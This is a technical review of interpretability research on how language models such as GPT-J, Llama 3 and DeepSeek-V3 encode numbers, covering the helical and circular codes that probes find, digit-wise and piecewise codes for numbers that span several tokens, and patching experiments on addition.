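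A short range also blurs neighbouring periods. Two waves are clearly distinct only if one completes about one more turn than the other within the range. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) encountered this blurring in Llama 3.1 8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They gave the model sums of two numbers from 1 to 100 and trained linear probes on the last token to predict the sine and cosine of the answer for every period from 1 to 150. The probes clearly picked out periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. At longer periods the signal was strong but more diffuse, and the team chose 50 and 100 partly because numerals are decimal.

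The answers in that experiment run from 2 to 200. Over this range, a wave of period 10 is clearly distinct from waves with periods below about 9.5 or above about 10.5. For a wave of period 100, the limits are about 67 and 200. A probe trained for period 90 or 120 will therefore succeed almost as well as one trained for 100, even if the model has only a circle of 100. A true circle of period 100 would produce the diffuse signal, but so would other slow curves.

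### Why a peak does not guarantee a readable remainder

A sharp peak at a short period does not show whether the model could use it. Fu and colleagues examine this question in a theorem about linear probes, which score each possible answer by taking a weighted sum of a vector's entries. If a linear probe can recover n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, a later part of the model could probably extract it just as simply.

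The numbers from 0 to N − 1 can be sorted into T groups by their remainder when divided by T, and each group has an average embedding. Let Φ be the total power at period T and at its fractions T/2, T/3 and so on. When T divides N, the variance between the group averages is exactly Φ/N. A linear probe can therefore beat chance only if there is some power at these periods, because all the averages coincide when Φ is zero.

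It isn't sufficient, because Φ depends only on the averages and not on how widely the members of each group scatter around them. The second half of the theorem states that for any T and any amount of power, there are embeddings from which no linear probe can read the remainder more than a hair better than chance. The proof builds them on a single line:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

The symbol ⌊n/T⌋ means n divided by T, rounded down. For T = 10, this removes the last digit of n, so 37 gives 7 in the first term and 3 in the second. Fu and colleagues illustrate the formula with 1,000 numbers and A = 5, then vary B.

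With B = 0.03, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38 on the line, and all those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so nine cuts separate the ten last digits perfectly. With B = 31, the number 37 moves to 128, between 40 at 124 and 41 at 129, and every longer stretch of the line contains all ten last digits. A linear probe can divide a line into at most ten intervals, one for each answer, so its accuracy falls to about 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

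The two cases have the same power at period 10 and its fractions. In both, the group averages are 5 apart and the variance between them is 206. Only the variance within the groups changes, from 0.75 to about 800,000.

When B is 50, the formula reduces to 5n, a straight line, and Φ is still the same. A straight line has no pattern that repeats every 10 numbers, and its spectrum slopes smoothly through period 10, with some power there but no peak. Power at a period is therefore little evidence of a repeating pattern unless it stands out from the neighbouring frequencies, and the case of B = 31 shows that even a peak that stands out can be useless to a linear probe.

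Real networks can behave like this too. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Its number embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's. The researchers scored linear probes on both networks with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 at chance and 100% for a perfect probe. Probes on the transformer reached 96% for remainders after division by 2 and 85% for division by 10, but those on the LSTM stayed at chance.

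The difference lay in the scatter within the groups, which in the LSTM was 8,569 times as large in its widest direction as in its narrowest. If the group averages differ mainly along the wide directions, the scatter obscures the gaps between them. For a given amount of power, the best separation a linear probe can find may vary by a factor of up to T − 1 times this ratio, or about 77,000 for T = 10. Spectra can't narrow this range because they don't include the directions.

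Four of the five authors, Deqing Fu, Tianyi Zhou, Vatsal Sharan and Robin Jia, also wrote the 2024 paper on GPT-2-XL, which the newer paper lists among several that inferred too much from spectra. The 2024 paper's conclusion about GPT-2-XL's embeddings has held up, even though the inference may have been unreliable, because the newer paper's probes can read the remainders from those embeddings.

### Which remainders pretrained models encode

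Fu and colleagues ran linear probes on the number embeddings of eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. They always tested on numbers that the probe had not seen in training. For division by 2, 5 and 10, κ was at least 98.4% in every model. Other divisors gave much more varied results (κ in %, where a negative value means slightly worse than guessing):

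| Model | Numbers tested | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 819 | −3.5 | 64.5 | −9.4 | 36.9 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2-XL | 819 | −10.4 | 77.6 | −12.8 | 32.0 | −8.7 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,000 | 34.3 | 95.7 | −7.1 | 29.9 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 877 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 5.7 | 49.5 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,000 | 73.7 | 98.8 | −10.1 | 53.6 | −1.1 | 99.9 |
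| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 999 | 48.5 | 84.0 | −8.1 | 41.4 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.8 | 82.0 | −10.2 | 54.5 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B parameters; 1,000 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 84.4 | 95.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

The probes fail on division by 7 and 9 in almost every model except DeepSeek-V3, where κ is 84.4% and 92.0% respectively. Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to scale or to newer models. Size alone doesn't explain the results for division by 3, where Mamba 2.8B does far better than Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has a related design and more than twice as many parameters.

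The column for 3 is relevant to aliasing because adding 100 to a number leaves all four phases of the helix unchanged but changes the remainder after division by 3. That remainder is 1 for 37 and 2 for 137. The probe for 3 is almost perfect on Llama 3 8B, so that model's embeddings separate these two numbers by something periodic that the four-period helix omits. By the first half of the theorem, the embeddings must contain some power at or very near period 3. If the circle of period 100 is real, adding a circle of period 3 would raise the range of the code from 100 to 300, and the first true alias of 37 would be 337.

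DeepSeek-V3 has circles of periods 5, 7, 8 and 9. No two of these numbers share a factor, so the remainders after division by them repeat together only every 2,520 numbers, a much longer range than the decimal periods provide. In principle, the four remainders identify every integer from 0 to 999 without a magnitude component or a circle of period 100. In practice, the κ values correspond to accuracies of about 99.8% for division by 5, 87% for 7, 96% for 8 and 93% for 9. If the errors are independent, all four remainders are correct for only about 77% of numbers.

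Fu and colleagues also probed numbers up to 999,999, for which the remainder has to reach the last of several tokens.

### How exactly a probe can recover the number

Remainders show which periods a model encodes, but recovering the number itself is a stricter test. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) designed a probe for this in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* and applied it to the embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. These models all have a token for each integer from 0 to 999.

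The probe starts from a fixed table that lists the values of many sine and cosine waves at each of these integers. One learned matrix converts each row of the table into 100 values, and another compresses an embedding into 100 values. The probe then outputs the integer whose values best match those of the embedding.

A fair test is hard to arrange because a model has only one embedding for each number. A probe trained on the embedding of 42 could memorize it, but without that embedding an ordinary classifier has no example of 42 to learn from. The fixed table solves this problem. Kadlčík and colleagues split the numbers into 20 parts of about 50 and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other 19. During training the probe chose only among the training numbers, but during testing it chose among all 1,000. It could identify 42 in testing only if the embedding of 42 lay where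 the waves fitted to the other numbers predicted. As a control, the team shuffled the embeddings among the numbers or replaced them with random vectors, and accuracy fell to zero.

On real embeddings, the probe was nearly perfect for almost every model. In Llama 3 1B it missed only 0, 4, 977 and 999, an accuracy of 99.6%. The numbers 0 and 999 are the ends of the range, where the probe has neighbours on only one side to learn from. The method itself may also contribute to the miss at 0. In later work with a related probe, Štefánik and colleagues found that all errors on days and months fell on the first item, Monday or January, and moved to Sunday or December when they reversed the list. They suspect that the probe systematically fails at the value zero.

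Kadlčík and colleagues' sine-wave probe consistently outperformed three others, which read the number from a straight line, a logarithmic scale or its binary digits. Earlier probes had recovered values only roughly, and many researchers had concluded that the embeddings were imprecise. The new result indicates that most of that imprecision came from the probes.

OLMo 2 32B is the exception, because its embeddings show little of the regular wave pattern and the sinusoidal probe does badly on them. The model still adds and subtracts very well, with error rates of 0.05% for addition of numbers below 500 and 0.37% for subtraction of numbers below 1,000. Accurate arithmetic therefore doesn't require regular waves in the embeddings, though the model might still build circles in its later layers. Štefánik and colleagues examined later layers but left out models with more than 30 billion parameters.

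The probe's near-perfect score means that the embeddings of these models contain no aliases within the single-token range, because picking the right one of 1,000 integers requires separating 37 from 137, 237 and every other number with the same last two digits. But the score doesn't show which features separate them. The table of waves can include slow ones that complete only a small part of a cycle over the whole range, and these can serve as a magnitude component.

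A number is also easiest to read from its embedding, which is the same vector every time, while deeper in the network the surrounding text adds variation. Štefánik and colleagues took activations from about 700,000 passages of natural text on subjects such as dates, medicine and cooking, and tested their probes on numbers left out of the training. They used a stricter version of the probe, in which each feature has to follow a single sine wave with a learned frequency. Accuracy was above 80% in nearly all cases and above 90% in most, with the weakest results in the first and last layers. These accuracies are high for a choice among 1,000 numbers, but noticeably lower than those for bare embeddings.

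Their probes trained on natural text also worked on synthetic mathematical prompts, but probes trained on those prompts transferred poorly to natural text. This suggests caution about results from arithmetic prompts, since a helix fitted on prompts such as "37+45=" may look cleaner than the representation of the same numbers in a recipe.

The depth at which a number can be recovered depends on the method. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained a separate circular probe for each digit on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and accuracy was low until the text had passed through the first three layers. The same kind of probe, trained on numerals, recovered up to 68.6% of the numbers from zero to fifty when they were written as words, at layer 14 of Llama 3 8B, in the middle of the network. At least part of the circular code therefore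 doesn't depend on digit tokens.

### How precise the magnitude component is

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how accurately GPT-J could add if it used only the size of the numbers. They took the activations for 0 to 99 after the first layer, reduced them to 50 dimensions and fitted a straight line. The line had an R² of 0.997, meaning it accounted for 99.7% of the variance. They then added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on the line, and counted a sum as correct if the result was closer to the right answer's position than to any other number's.

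For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time. GPT-J itself got more than 80% of the same sums right.

The size of the leftover error explains why such a good fit performs so poorly. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of about 833, and 0.3% of that is 2.5, so a typical reading from the line is off by about 1.6. Adding two readings raises the typical error to 2.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, only 18% of sums land within half a unit of the right answer, which closely matches the experiment.

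The same error is small compared with a difference of 10. Half that difference is about three times the typical error of a single reading, so the line alone would confuse 37 with 47 less than once in a thousand trials. Relative to its error, GPT-J's fitted line is about six times as long as the line in the previous section's example, which had a length of 2 and noise of 0.2. Some of this precision is probably an artefact, because fitting 50 dimensions to only 100 numbers makes the line look better than it would on numbers left out of the fit, and the test included no variation from surrounding text. Still, the magnitude component in GPT-J seems able to help with the tens digit, which would reduce the reliance on the circle of period 100, but it is nearly useless for the last digit.

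In GPT-2-XL's outputs, different waves also carry different information about the answer. Zhou and colleagues kept only one wave at a time from the layers of their fine-tuned model. With only the period-2 wave, the answer was correctly even or odd 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 wave, the answer was wrong in more than 96% of cases, but the wrong answers clustered around the right one. This wave makes only one turn from 0 to 520, so in this range it is in effect a measure of size.

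How precision changes over a longer range depends on the scale of the magnitude component. Some studies had found a linear scale and others a logarithmic one, on which pairs of numbers with the same ratio are the same distance apart. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that both are right because the scale is logarithmic overall but close enough to linear over short ranges for a linear probe to work. In its measurements, differences in the logarithm accounted for 55–63% of the variation in distance between numbers' activations, and differences in the number of digits accounted for 8–15%.

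Precision also depends on the surrounding text. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), linear probes predicted the logarithm of a number from the activations of Mistral 7B with an R² above 0.998 on synthetic prompts, which is similar to the fit for GPT-J. The R² was only 0.51 on numbers in scientific papers, where they play many different roles, and a fit that weak would allow only a rough estimate of a number's size.

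The numbers 37 and 137 differ by 100 and share their last two digits, as do 837 and 937, but on a logarithmic scale the first gap is more than eleven times as wide as the second. The break at 100 also separates 37 from 137, while there is no such break between 837 and 937. A magnitude component of this kind therefore helps least with pairs near the top of the single-token range.

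## What can be read from numbers that span several tokens

The vector at the last token of a long number is the first that can represent the whole number, so researchers usually train their probes on it.

### One long helix or a code for each piece

A model could build a single helix for the whole value, starting from the circles it already has for the pieces. Since 1037 is 10 × 103 + 7, its phase on a circle of period T equals the phase of 103 on a circle of period T/10 plus the phase of 7 on a circle of period T. For T = 100, the piece "103" contributes 108° and "7" contributes 25.2°, which add up to 133.2°, the phase that the helix formula gives for 1037. For T = 1,000, the first piece contributes its phase on the circle of period 100. The model could therefore use circles with shorter periods for the first piece to build circles with longer periods for the whole number, through the same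 addition of angles used to add 37 and 45.

The power of 10 that multiplies the first piece depends on the length of the last piece. In "123456", 123 is multiplied by 1,000, so a circle of period 10,000 for the whole number needs the phase of 123 on the circle of period 10. In "1234", 123 is multiplied by 10, so the same circle needs the phase of 123 on a circle of period 1,000. A model that built one long helix would have to use a different circle for 123 depending on the length of the last piece.

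The alternative is a piecewise code, in which each piece has its own circles and attention copies the codes of earlier pieces into the vector at the last piece. Each copy needs its own directions, because two phases written onto the same pair of directions would merge into one point. Each circle has to cover at most 1,000 numbers, and two numbers look alike only if the model confuses or drops a piece.

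The two schemes disagree about which numbers are hard to tell apart. A long helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 gives the same phases to any two numbers that differ by 100, whatever their length. In a piecewise code, the effect of adding 100 depends on where the tokenizer cuts the number:

| Numbers | Pieces in Llama 3 | Difference within the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 37 and 137 | "37"; "137" | 100 |
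| 1037 and 1137 | "103", "7"; "113", "7" | 10 |
| 12037 and 12137 | "120", "37"; "121", "37" | 1 |
| 123037 and 123137 | "123", "037"; "123", "137" | 100 |
| 1000037 and 1000137 | "100", "003", "7"; "100", "013", "7" | 10 |

With four equal circles, a difference of 10 is the hardest below 90 to distinguish, and a difference of 1 is fairly easy. A code that represents each token separately could therefore separate 12037 from 12137 more reliably than 1037 from 1137, although the first pair is much closer in relative size. Studies of the numbers from 0 to 999 also leave out Llama 3's 110 tokens with leading zeros, such as "003" and "037", which occur mostly inside longer numbers.

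If a model encodes the number as a long helix, a probe on the last piece should find circles with long periods that track the whole value. The leading digits should also stay at least roughly readable however long the number is, because the magnitude component and the circles with the longest periods encode them. If the model uses a piecewise code, a probe should recover each earlier piece as a number from 0 to 999, with more errors for pieces further back. The last few digits should be easy to read in either case, so reading them correctly doesn't show which code the model uses.

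### Remainders of numbers up to 999,999

Fu and colleagues trained probes to read a number's remainder after division by various divisors, using numbers up to 999,999. The probes read the activation at the number's last token in the middle layer of each model. The table gives κ in percent for four of the divisors, and its last row is a calculation explained below.

| Model | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 7 |
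|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-2-XL | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.1 | 98.4 | 92.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 | −0.5 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 2.7 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3, last piece alone | 100 | 99.2 | 91.0 | about 0 |

Fu and colleagues call this a harder test than the one on single tokens, because the last token alone does not determine the number. They say the result extends to division by 10,000 but give no figures. If the last token of a Llama 3 number held only one digit, a κ of 92% for division by 1,000 would mean the model had moved two more digits to that position.

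For most numbers below a million, the last token holds three digits. In 123456 it is "456", which is the remainder after division by 1,000. A probe can read this remainder from the embedding of "456" without any information about "123".

How much of the score this explains depends on how the researchers drew the numbers, which they do not state. In a uniform draw from 1,000 to 999,999, 90.1% of the numbers have six digits, 9.0% have five and 0.9% have four. A probe given only the last piece would get every six-digit number right. It would have to guess one missing digit for five-digit numbers, with a one-in-ten chance of being right, and two for four-digit numbers, with a one-in-a-hundred chance. Its accuracy would be 91.0%, and its κ would round to the same value because chance accuracy is 0.1%.

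Under a uniform draw, the last piece alone could therefore account for all of Llama 3.2 1B's score of 88.4% and all but about one point of the 92.1% that the two larger Llama models reach. That extra point may come from the earlier piece, but it is too small to be strong evidence. If the sample instead contained equal numbers of four-, five- and six-digit numbers, the last piece alone would give a κ of only 37%, and a score of 92% would be strong evidence that digits move between pieces. Fu and colleagues balanced the digit counts in an addition experiment in the same paper, so both cases are plausible.

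The high scores of GPT-2 and Mamba 2.8B are harder to attribute to the last token alone. GPT-2's tokenizer has single tokens for only 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999, and Mamba's has them for 877. When a long number ends in three digits that have no token of their own, its last token usually holds only one or two of them, so the rest must be inferred from other information. The split itself provides some, since a last token of "11" suggests that the tokenizer had no token for the longer ending. Even so, κ values of 98% to 99% probably require some information from earlier tokens. Falcon-Mamba 7B has single tokens for 999 of the 1,000 numbers, and its score of 92.7% is close to the Llama scores.

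Division by 7 looks like the better test, because every token affects the remainder. For a six-digit number in Llama 3, there is a simple rule. Because 1,001 is a multiple of 7, the number has the same remainder as its second token minus its first. For example, 123456 and 456 − 123 = 333 both leave a remainder of 4. No model in the table scores a κ above 2.7% on this test.

The earlier pieces may still be present despite this failure. Probes on single tokens also fail to read remainders after division by 7 in all seven models, so even a perfect copy of "123" next to "456" would give the probe no remainders to subtract. DeepSeek-V3, the one model whose embeddings show these remainders, is not in this experiment. The result still rules out a readable circle of period 7 for the whole value, which would have extended the range of a long helix.

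The remainder after division by 3 would be a more informative test in Llama 3 8B, whose single-token embeddings encode it almost perfectly. Every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 3, so a long number has the same remainder as the sum of its pieces, however it is split into tokens. If a linear probe could read the remainder of the full number almost perfectly, that would mean the model had combined the pieces into one phase, because the probe cannot fully do this addition itself.

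### Recovering the earlier pieces

Štefánik and colleagues directly tested which pieces of a long number a probe can recover from the number's last token. In BBC news articles published after the models' training cutoff or release, they replaced the numbers with ones of two to six pieces, from a thousand up to 10^18. They then used sine-wave probes to try to identify each earlier piece from among 1,000 possible values.

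In the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the probe recovered the immediately preceding piece 99% of the time. Guessing would succeed once in 1,000 tries, and the last piece's own digits give no clue to the piece before it, so the last-piece objection does not apply here. For a two-piece number such as 1037, the vector at "7" contains nearly all the information needed to distinguish 1037 from any other four-digit number, such as 1137.

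The probe's accuracy drops quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, which start at about a billion. It is close to zero for the fifth preceding token. In the 18-digit number 123456789012345678, for example, the probe can recover "345" from the token "678" but almost never "123".

The first three digits contribute most to the size of the number. A long helix ought to preserve them at least as well as the middle digits, whereas a piecewise code with limited capacity would drop the piece furthest from the last token. The pattern fits the piecewise code better. It doesn't rule out a rough magnitude component for the whole number, because only exact answers count as successes for the probe. A vector that only narrowed the leading piece to between 100 and 150 would almost always count as a failure.

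Even when the score is near zero, the leading piece still has its own vector at its own position. Later tokens can attend to that position, for instance when the model copies the number or adds its pieces one at a time. The decline in the score measures how much of a long number can be read from one vector, and the model may be able to handle much larger numbers than that.

A second method, TunedLens, gave conflicting results. This general-purpose tool learns, for each layer, a simple transformation from that layer's activation to the model's final scores for the next token. It could not recover number pieces more than two tokens back, and within that distance it succeeded only about 50% of the time. For comparison, Štefánik and colleagues also applied it to 1,000 fairly common non-number tokens, and it could recover some of these up to five tokens later.

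Štefánik and colleagues attribute the conflict to TunedLens, which they consider poorly suited to numbers. Their explanation is plausible because each method gives only a lower bound on what a vector contains, so one probe's success outweighs another's failure. TunedLens also reads information in the form the model uses to predict its next token, so it could miss a copy of "103" stored for later use, which may lie in quite different directions.

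If vectors also retain ordinary words for several tokens, as the TunedLens result suggests, the copy of "103" at "7" may be part of a general memory for recent text. Finding the copy with a probe therefore does not establish that the model treats it as 103 tens.

### One circle for each digit

The circular probes that Levy and Geva trained on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B divide numbers more finely, with one circle of ten positions for each decimal digit. They gave both models the numbers from 1 to 2,000 and took the vector at the last token. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers and tested them on the other 200, counting a number as correct only if every digit was right.

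About half of these numbers have two tokens in Llama 3, and their last token is always a single digit. A probe that had only the "7" of 1037 could get the hundreds and tens digits right only by chance, about once in 100 trials. With the last token alone, overall accuracy could therefore reach only about 50%. Levy and Geva measured 91% on average from the third layer onwards and 96% at the best layer. Even if every error at the best layer fell on a two-token number, the probes would still have read about 92% of those numbers correctly.

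Mistral 7B reads one digit per token, so the vector at the "7" of 1037 has to hold the contents of three earlier tokens. The average accuracy was 92%, and at the best layer the probes made no errors on the test numbers. Together with the 99% that Štefánik and colleagues found, this is strong evidence that the last token of a four-digit number identifies the whole number. But the numbers in this test stop at 2,000, so in Llama 3 the first token ranges only from "100" to "200".

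The probes give less evidence about the form in which the model carries the earlier pieces. Ten numbers, 1030 to 1039, begin with the piece "103", and a random split puts about nine of them in the training set. A probe could therefore learn that the copy of "103" means a hundreds digit of 0 and a tens digit of 3 without using any circle in the model.

Levy and Geva also tried other number bases. With base 5, the average accuracy was 67% in Llama and 72% in Mistral, and no other base except 10 exceeded 16%. For two-token numbers, tokenization gives base 10 an advantage, because each decimal digit lies within one token, while a base-7 digit can depend on both. Base 10 has no such advantage for single-token numbers, because the probe is tested on tokens that were not in its training data. The success of base 10 on these numbers is therefore good evidence that the model itself has features for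 the separate digits.

These single-token results also help show whether the slow circle returns after 100 numbers, which a helix fitted on 0 to 99 cannot show. The tens-digit probe reads 3 from the vector for 37 and also from the vectors for 137, 237 and so on up to 937. Levy and Geva also grouped the activations of 0 to 999 by tens digit and averaged each group, which removed the influence of the hundreds digit, and the ten averages formed a circle. So at least in Llama 3 8B, something in the representation repeats every 100 numbers. The hundreds digit, which can also be read from a circle, separates 37 from 137.

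It is unclear whether the circle for the tens has only ten positions or is the smooth circle of period 100. On the smooth circle, noise would cause errors mainly for numbers that end in 0 or 9, because they are next to a change in the tens digit. Sorting the probe's errors by last digit would therefore show which kind of circle the model has.

Levy and Geva's probes rarely recovered a whole number from a single circle. In base 2,000, each number is one digit on a circle of 2,000 positions, and the probes were right in 2% of cases in Llama and 3% in Mistral at their best layers. This is weaker evidence against a long helix than it seems, because neighbouring numbers on such a circle are only 0.18° apart and the probe would have to find the angle to within 0.09°. A nested code does not need that precision, because its shorter circles supply the last digits, but the test gave the probe only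 one circle at a time.

### The digit the model needs next

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied how Gemma 2 2B, which also reads and writes one digit per token, adds two three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000. They trained probes to read the hundreds digit of the answer from the vector at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer.

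A circular probe reached about 92% accuracy in the last four or five of the model's 26 layers. It did as well as a small neural network trained for the same task, while a probe that fit the digits along a straight line failed in every layer. Sun and colleagues plotted the activations and found no grouping by hundreds digit in layer 15, but clusters arranged in a circle in layer 25. The digit circle for the answer appears late in the network, as the model computes the sum.

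The equals sign also holds information about both operands. At layer 5, small neural networks trained as probes recovered the digits of the second operand with 98% to 100% accuracy and those of the first with 88% to 95%. The first operand is further from the equals sign, so the difference resembles the decline with distance that Štefánik and colleagues found. Because these probes can detect patterns of any shape, their success doesn't show that the operands are encoded there as circles.

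Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with operands from 100 to 99,999, and the probes still performed well. This is one of the few tests of a circular probe on operands above 1,000, but the probes read only the first digit of the answer, which is 8 for both 840 and 84,000. The experiment shows that a circle with ten positions works for the leading digit of long sums, but it does not show how the model represents the value of the sum.

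A model that writes one digit at a time may never need the whole value in one place. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) tested this idea in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* by training small transformers from scratch on three-digit addition. They separately varied whether the models received the operands, and wrote the answer, as one token or as three single digits. To keep the task simple, the single-digit versions wrote the units digit first.

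When the model had to write one digit at a time, linear probes at the equals sign could read only the units digit, the first one it needed. Probe accuracy for the tens and hundreds digits stayed close to chance in every layer. When the model had to write the whole answer as one token, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer. How the operands were split into tokens made almost no difference, and circular probes showed the same overall pattern.

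These models have only four layers, and ordinary addition is less convenient for them. A model that writes the hundreds digit first, as Gemma does, has to account for any carry from the lower digits. Baeumel and colleagues find that models partly work out later digits when the task requires it, even though training does not directly reward this. Still, their result suggests how to interpret the circle in Gemma. The probe finds the hundreds digit at the equals sign because the model is about to write it, and the tens and units digits need not be there in the same form. The same reasoning applies to three-digit blocks in Llama 3, since the model writes each block of a long answer in a separate step.

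### Operands of 1,000 or more

No published work appears to fit the helix formula to operands of 1,000 or more. Recent work on the geometry of addition in Llama 3 also tends to stay within the single-token range. For example, *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), which studies how directions for digits rotate into one another, uses operands from 1 to 999 and keeps only sums from 200 to 999.

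The closest study of large operands is *The Shape of Addition* by Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026). They had Qwen3-4B solve 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. Qwen handles one digit per token. They recorded the last layer's activation each time the model was about to write a digit, and focused on the fifth digit of the answer.

In a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, which places similar activations close together, the activations formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. Each cluster split into three strands according to the carry from the column to the right, which can be 0, 1 or 2 when a problem has three operands.

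The strands also varied smoothly with what Wen and colleagues call the carry potential, which is the amount the lower columns contribute to the current one before rounding down to get the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. Potentials of 0.1 and 0.9 both give a carry of 0, but activations for 0.9 were closer to those with a carry of 1.

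The carry potential resembles a local magnitude component. It tracks the approximate size of the part of the sum to the right of the current digit, and it only needs to be precise enough to decide the carry. The vector at each step thus seems to hold one digit and a graded estimate of what the lower columns add. If the model computes sums this way, it doesn't need a circle with a period in the billions to produce an eleven-digit answer.

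This evidence favours a local code but does not rule out a long helix. The model turns its result into a choice of token in the last layer, so we would expect clusters by output digit there. UMAP preserves which points are neighbours but can bend or cut larger shapes, and a map of the last layer would not show a helix for the operands in an earlier layer.

A direct test could train a probe on numbers of one length and apply it to longer ones. Levy and Geva trained each of their probes on one-piece and two-piece numbers together, which allows a probe to learn a different rule for each kind. In Llama 3, a tens-digit probe could instead be trained only on the numbers 0 to 999 and then tested on 1037, which is split into "103" and "7". A long helix gives 1037 the same phase as 37 on the circle of period 100, so the probe should output 3. Under a piecewise code, it should output 0, because the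 last piece is "7" and the 3 is in the copy of "103", in directions the probe did not learn to use.

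## What happens when the periodic features are replaced or removed

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe can read from a vector, researchers have to change the vector and see what happens to the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this for addition of two numbers from 0 to 99. On all 10,000 such problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. They studied GPT-J in most detail despite its lower score, because its simpler MLP design makes single neurons easier to interpret.

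### Adding by rotation

To add 37 and 45 on the circle of period 100, a network can add their angles, 133.2° and 162°, and get 295.2°, the angle for 82. This method, which Nanda and colleagues had found in their small network for modular addition, later became known as the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J uses it for ordinary addition, in four steps:

1. The model represents 37 and 45 as helices, each at its own token.
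2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token, the equals sign. (An attention head is one of the 16 parts of an attention layer in GPT-J, and each head moves information separately.)
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn the two helices into the helix for 82.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with help from a few attention heads, read this helix and raise the logit of the token "82".

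The evidence for the second step comes from patching attention heads. Patching just 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads has 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 mainly pass on the helices for the operands, five write the helix for the sum directly to the logits, and four do some of both.

The MLPs contribute more to the answer than the attention heads do. To separate the MLPs that build the answer from those that read it out, Kantamneni and Tegmark measured how much of each MLP's effect on the logits is direct and how much passes through later layers. Most of the effect of MLPs 14 to 18 is indirect, and the helix for the sum fits their outputs better with each layer. From layer 19 on, the fit gets worse and more of each MLP's effect is direct.

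The third step is the least understood. The residual stream holds the cosine and sine of an angle, not the angle itself, so adding two vectors does not add their angles. The network needs something like the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for the sine. For 37 and 45 on the circle of period 100, the identity gives (−0.685)(−0.951) − (0.729)(0.309) = 0.426, which is the cosine of 295.2°. It multiplies a value from one operand by a value from the other, and GPT-J's MLPs have no direct way to multiply. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed curve, so many neurons together would have to approximate the products. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses such identities, but they could not isolate the computation in the model. They also point out that small networks trained on modular addition sometimes find the angle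 of the sum by a different route.

Kantamneni and Tegmark selected 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, that were enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the prompts when all the others stayed at their average values. They examined how the input to each neuron varies with the sum a + b, and the most common periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100. The sums cover almost two turns of the circle of period 100, so finding that period here is stronger evidence of repetition than finding it for the operands. At least some of these neurons probably respond in a similar way to sums of 37 and 137.

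### Replacing an activation with a fitted helix

In their main test of the operand helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on prompts such as "12+45=" and replaced the vector at "12" with the helix's fitted vector for 37. They measured how much this raised the logit of "82", the answer to "37+45=", and averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts, all of which the model answers correctly.

The helix was compared with the model's actual activation for 37 and with three other approximations. The figures are the highest average rise each one reached at any layer.

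| Inserted vector | Rise in the logit of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Full activation | 8.34 |
| Helix (four circles and a line) | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| PCA (the nine directions in which the activations vary most) | 6.13 |
| Polynomial (a, a², and so on up to a⁹) | 3.09 |

The helix keeps 86% of the full effect with nine values per number. It does better than principal component analysis (PCA), which also uses nine values but preserves as much of the variation as possible. So the helix seems to capture the part of the variation that addition depends on. The degree-nine polynomial can follow a number's approximate size, but it changes direction at most eight times, so it cannot follow the last digit, which cycles from 0 to 9 ten times between 0 and 99.

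A flexible formula might fit anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a helix to the same activations with the numbers in random order. Inserting that helix had no real effect on the answer. They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and inserted it for the other 20%, and it still did better than PCA. The helix also worked for the second operand and in the other two models. When they allowed only one circle in Pythia-6.9B, period 100 worked best, as one would expect, since only that circle gives each operand its own position.

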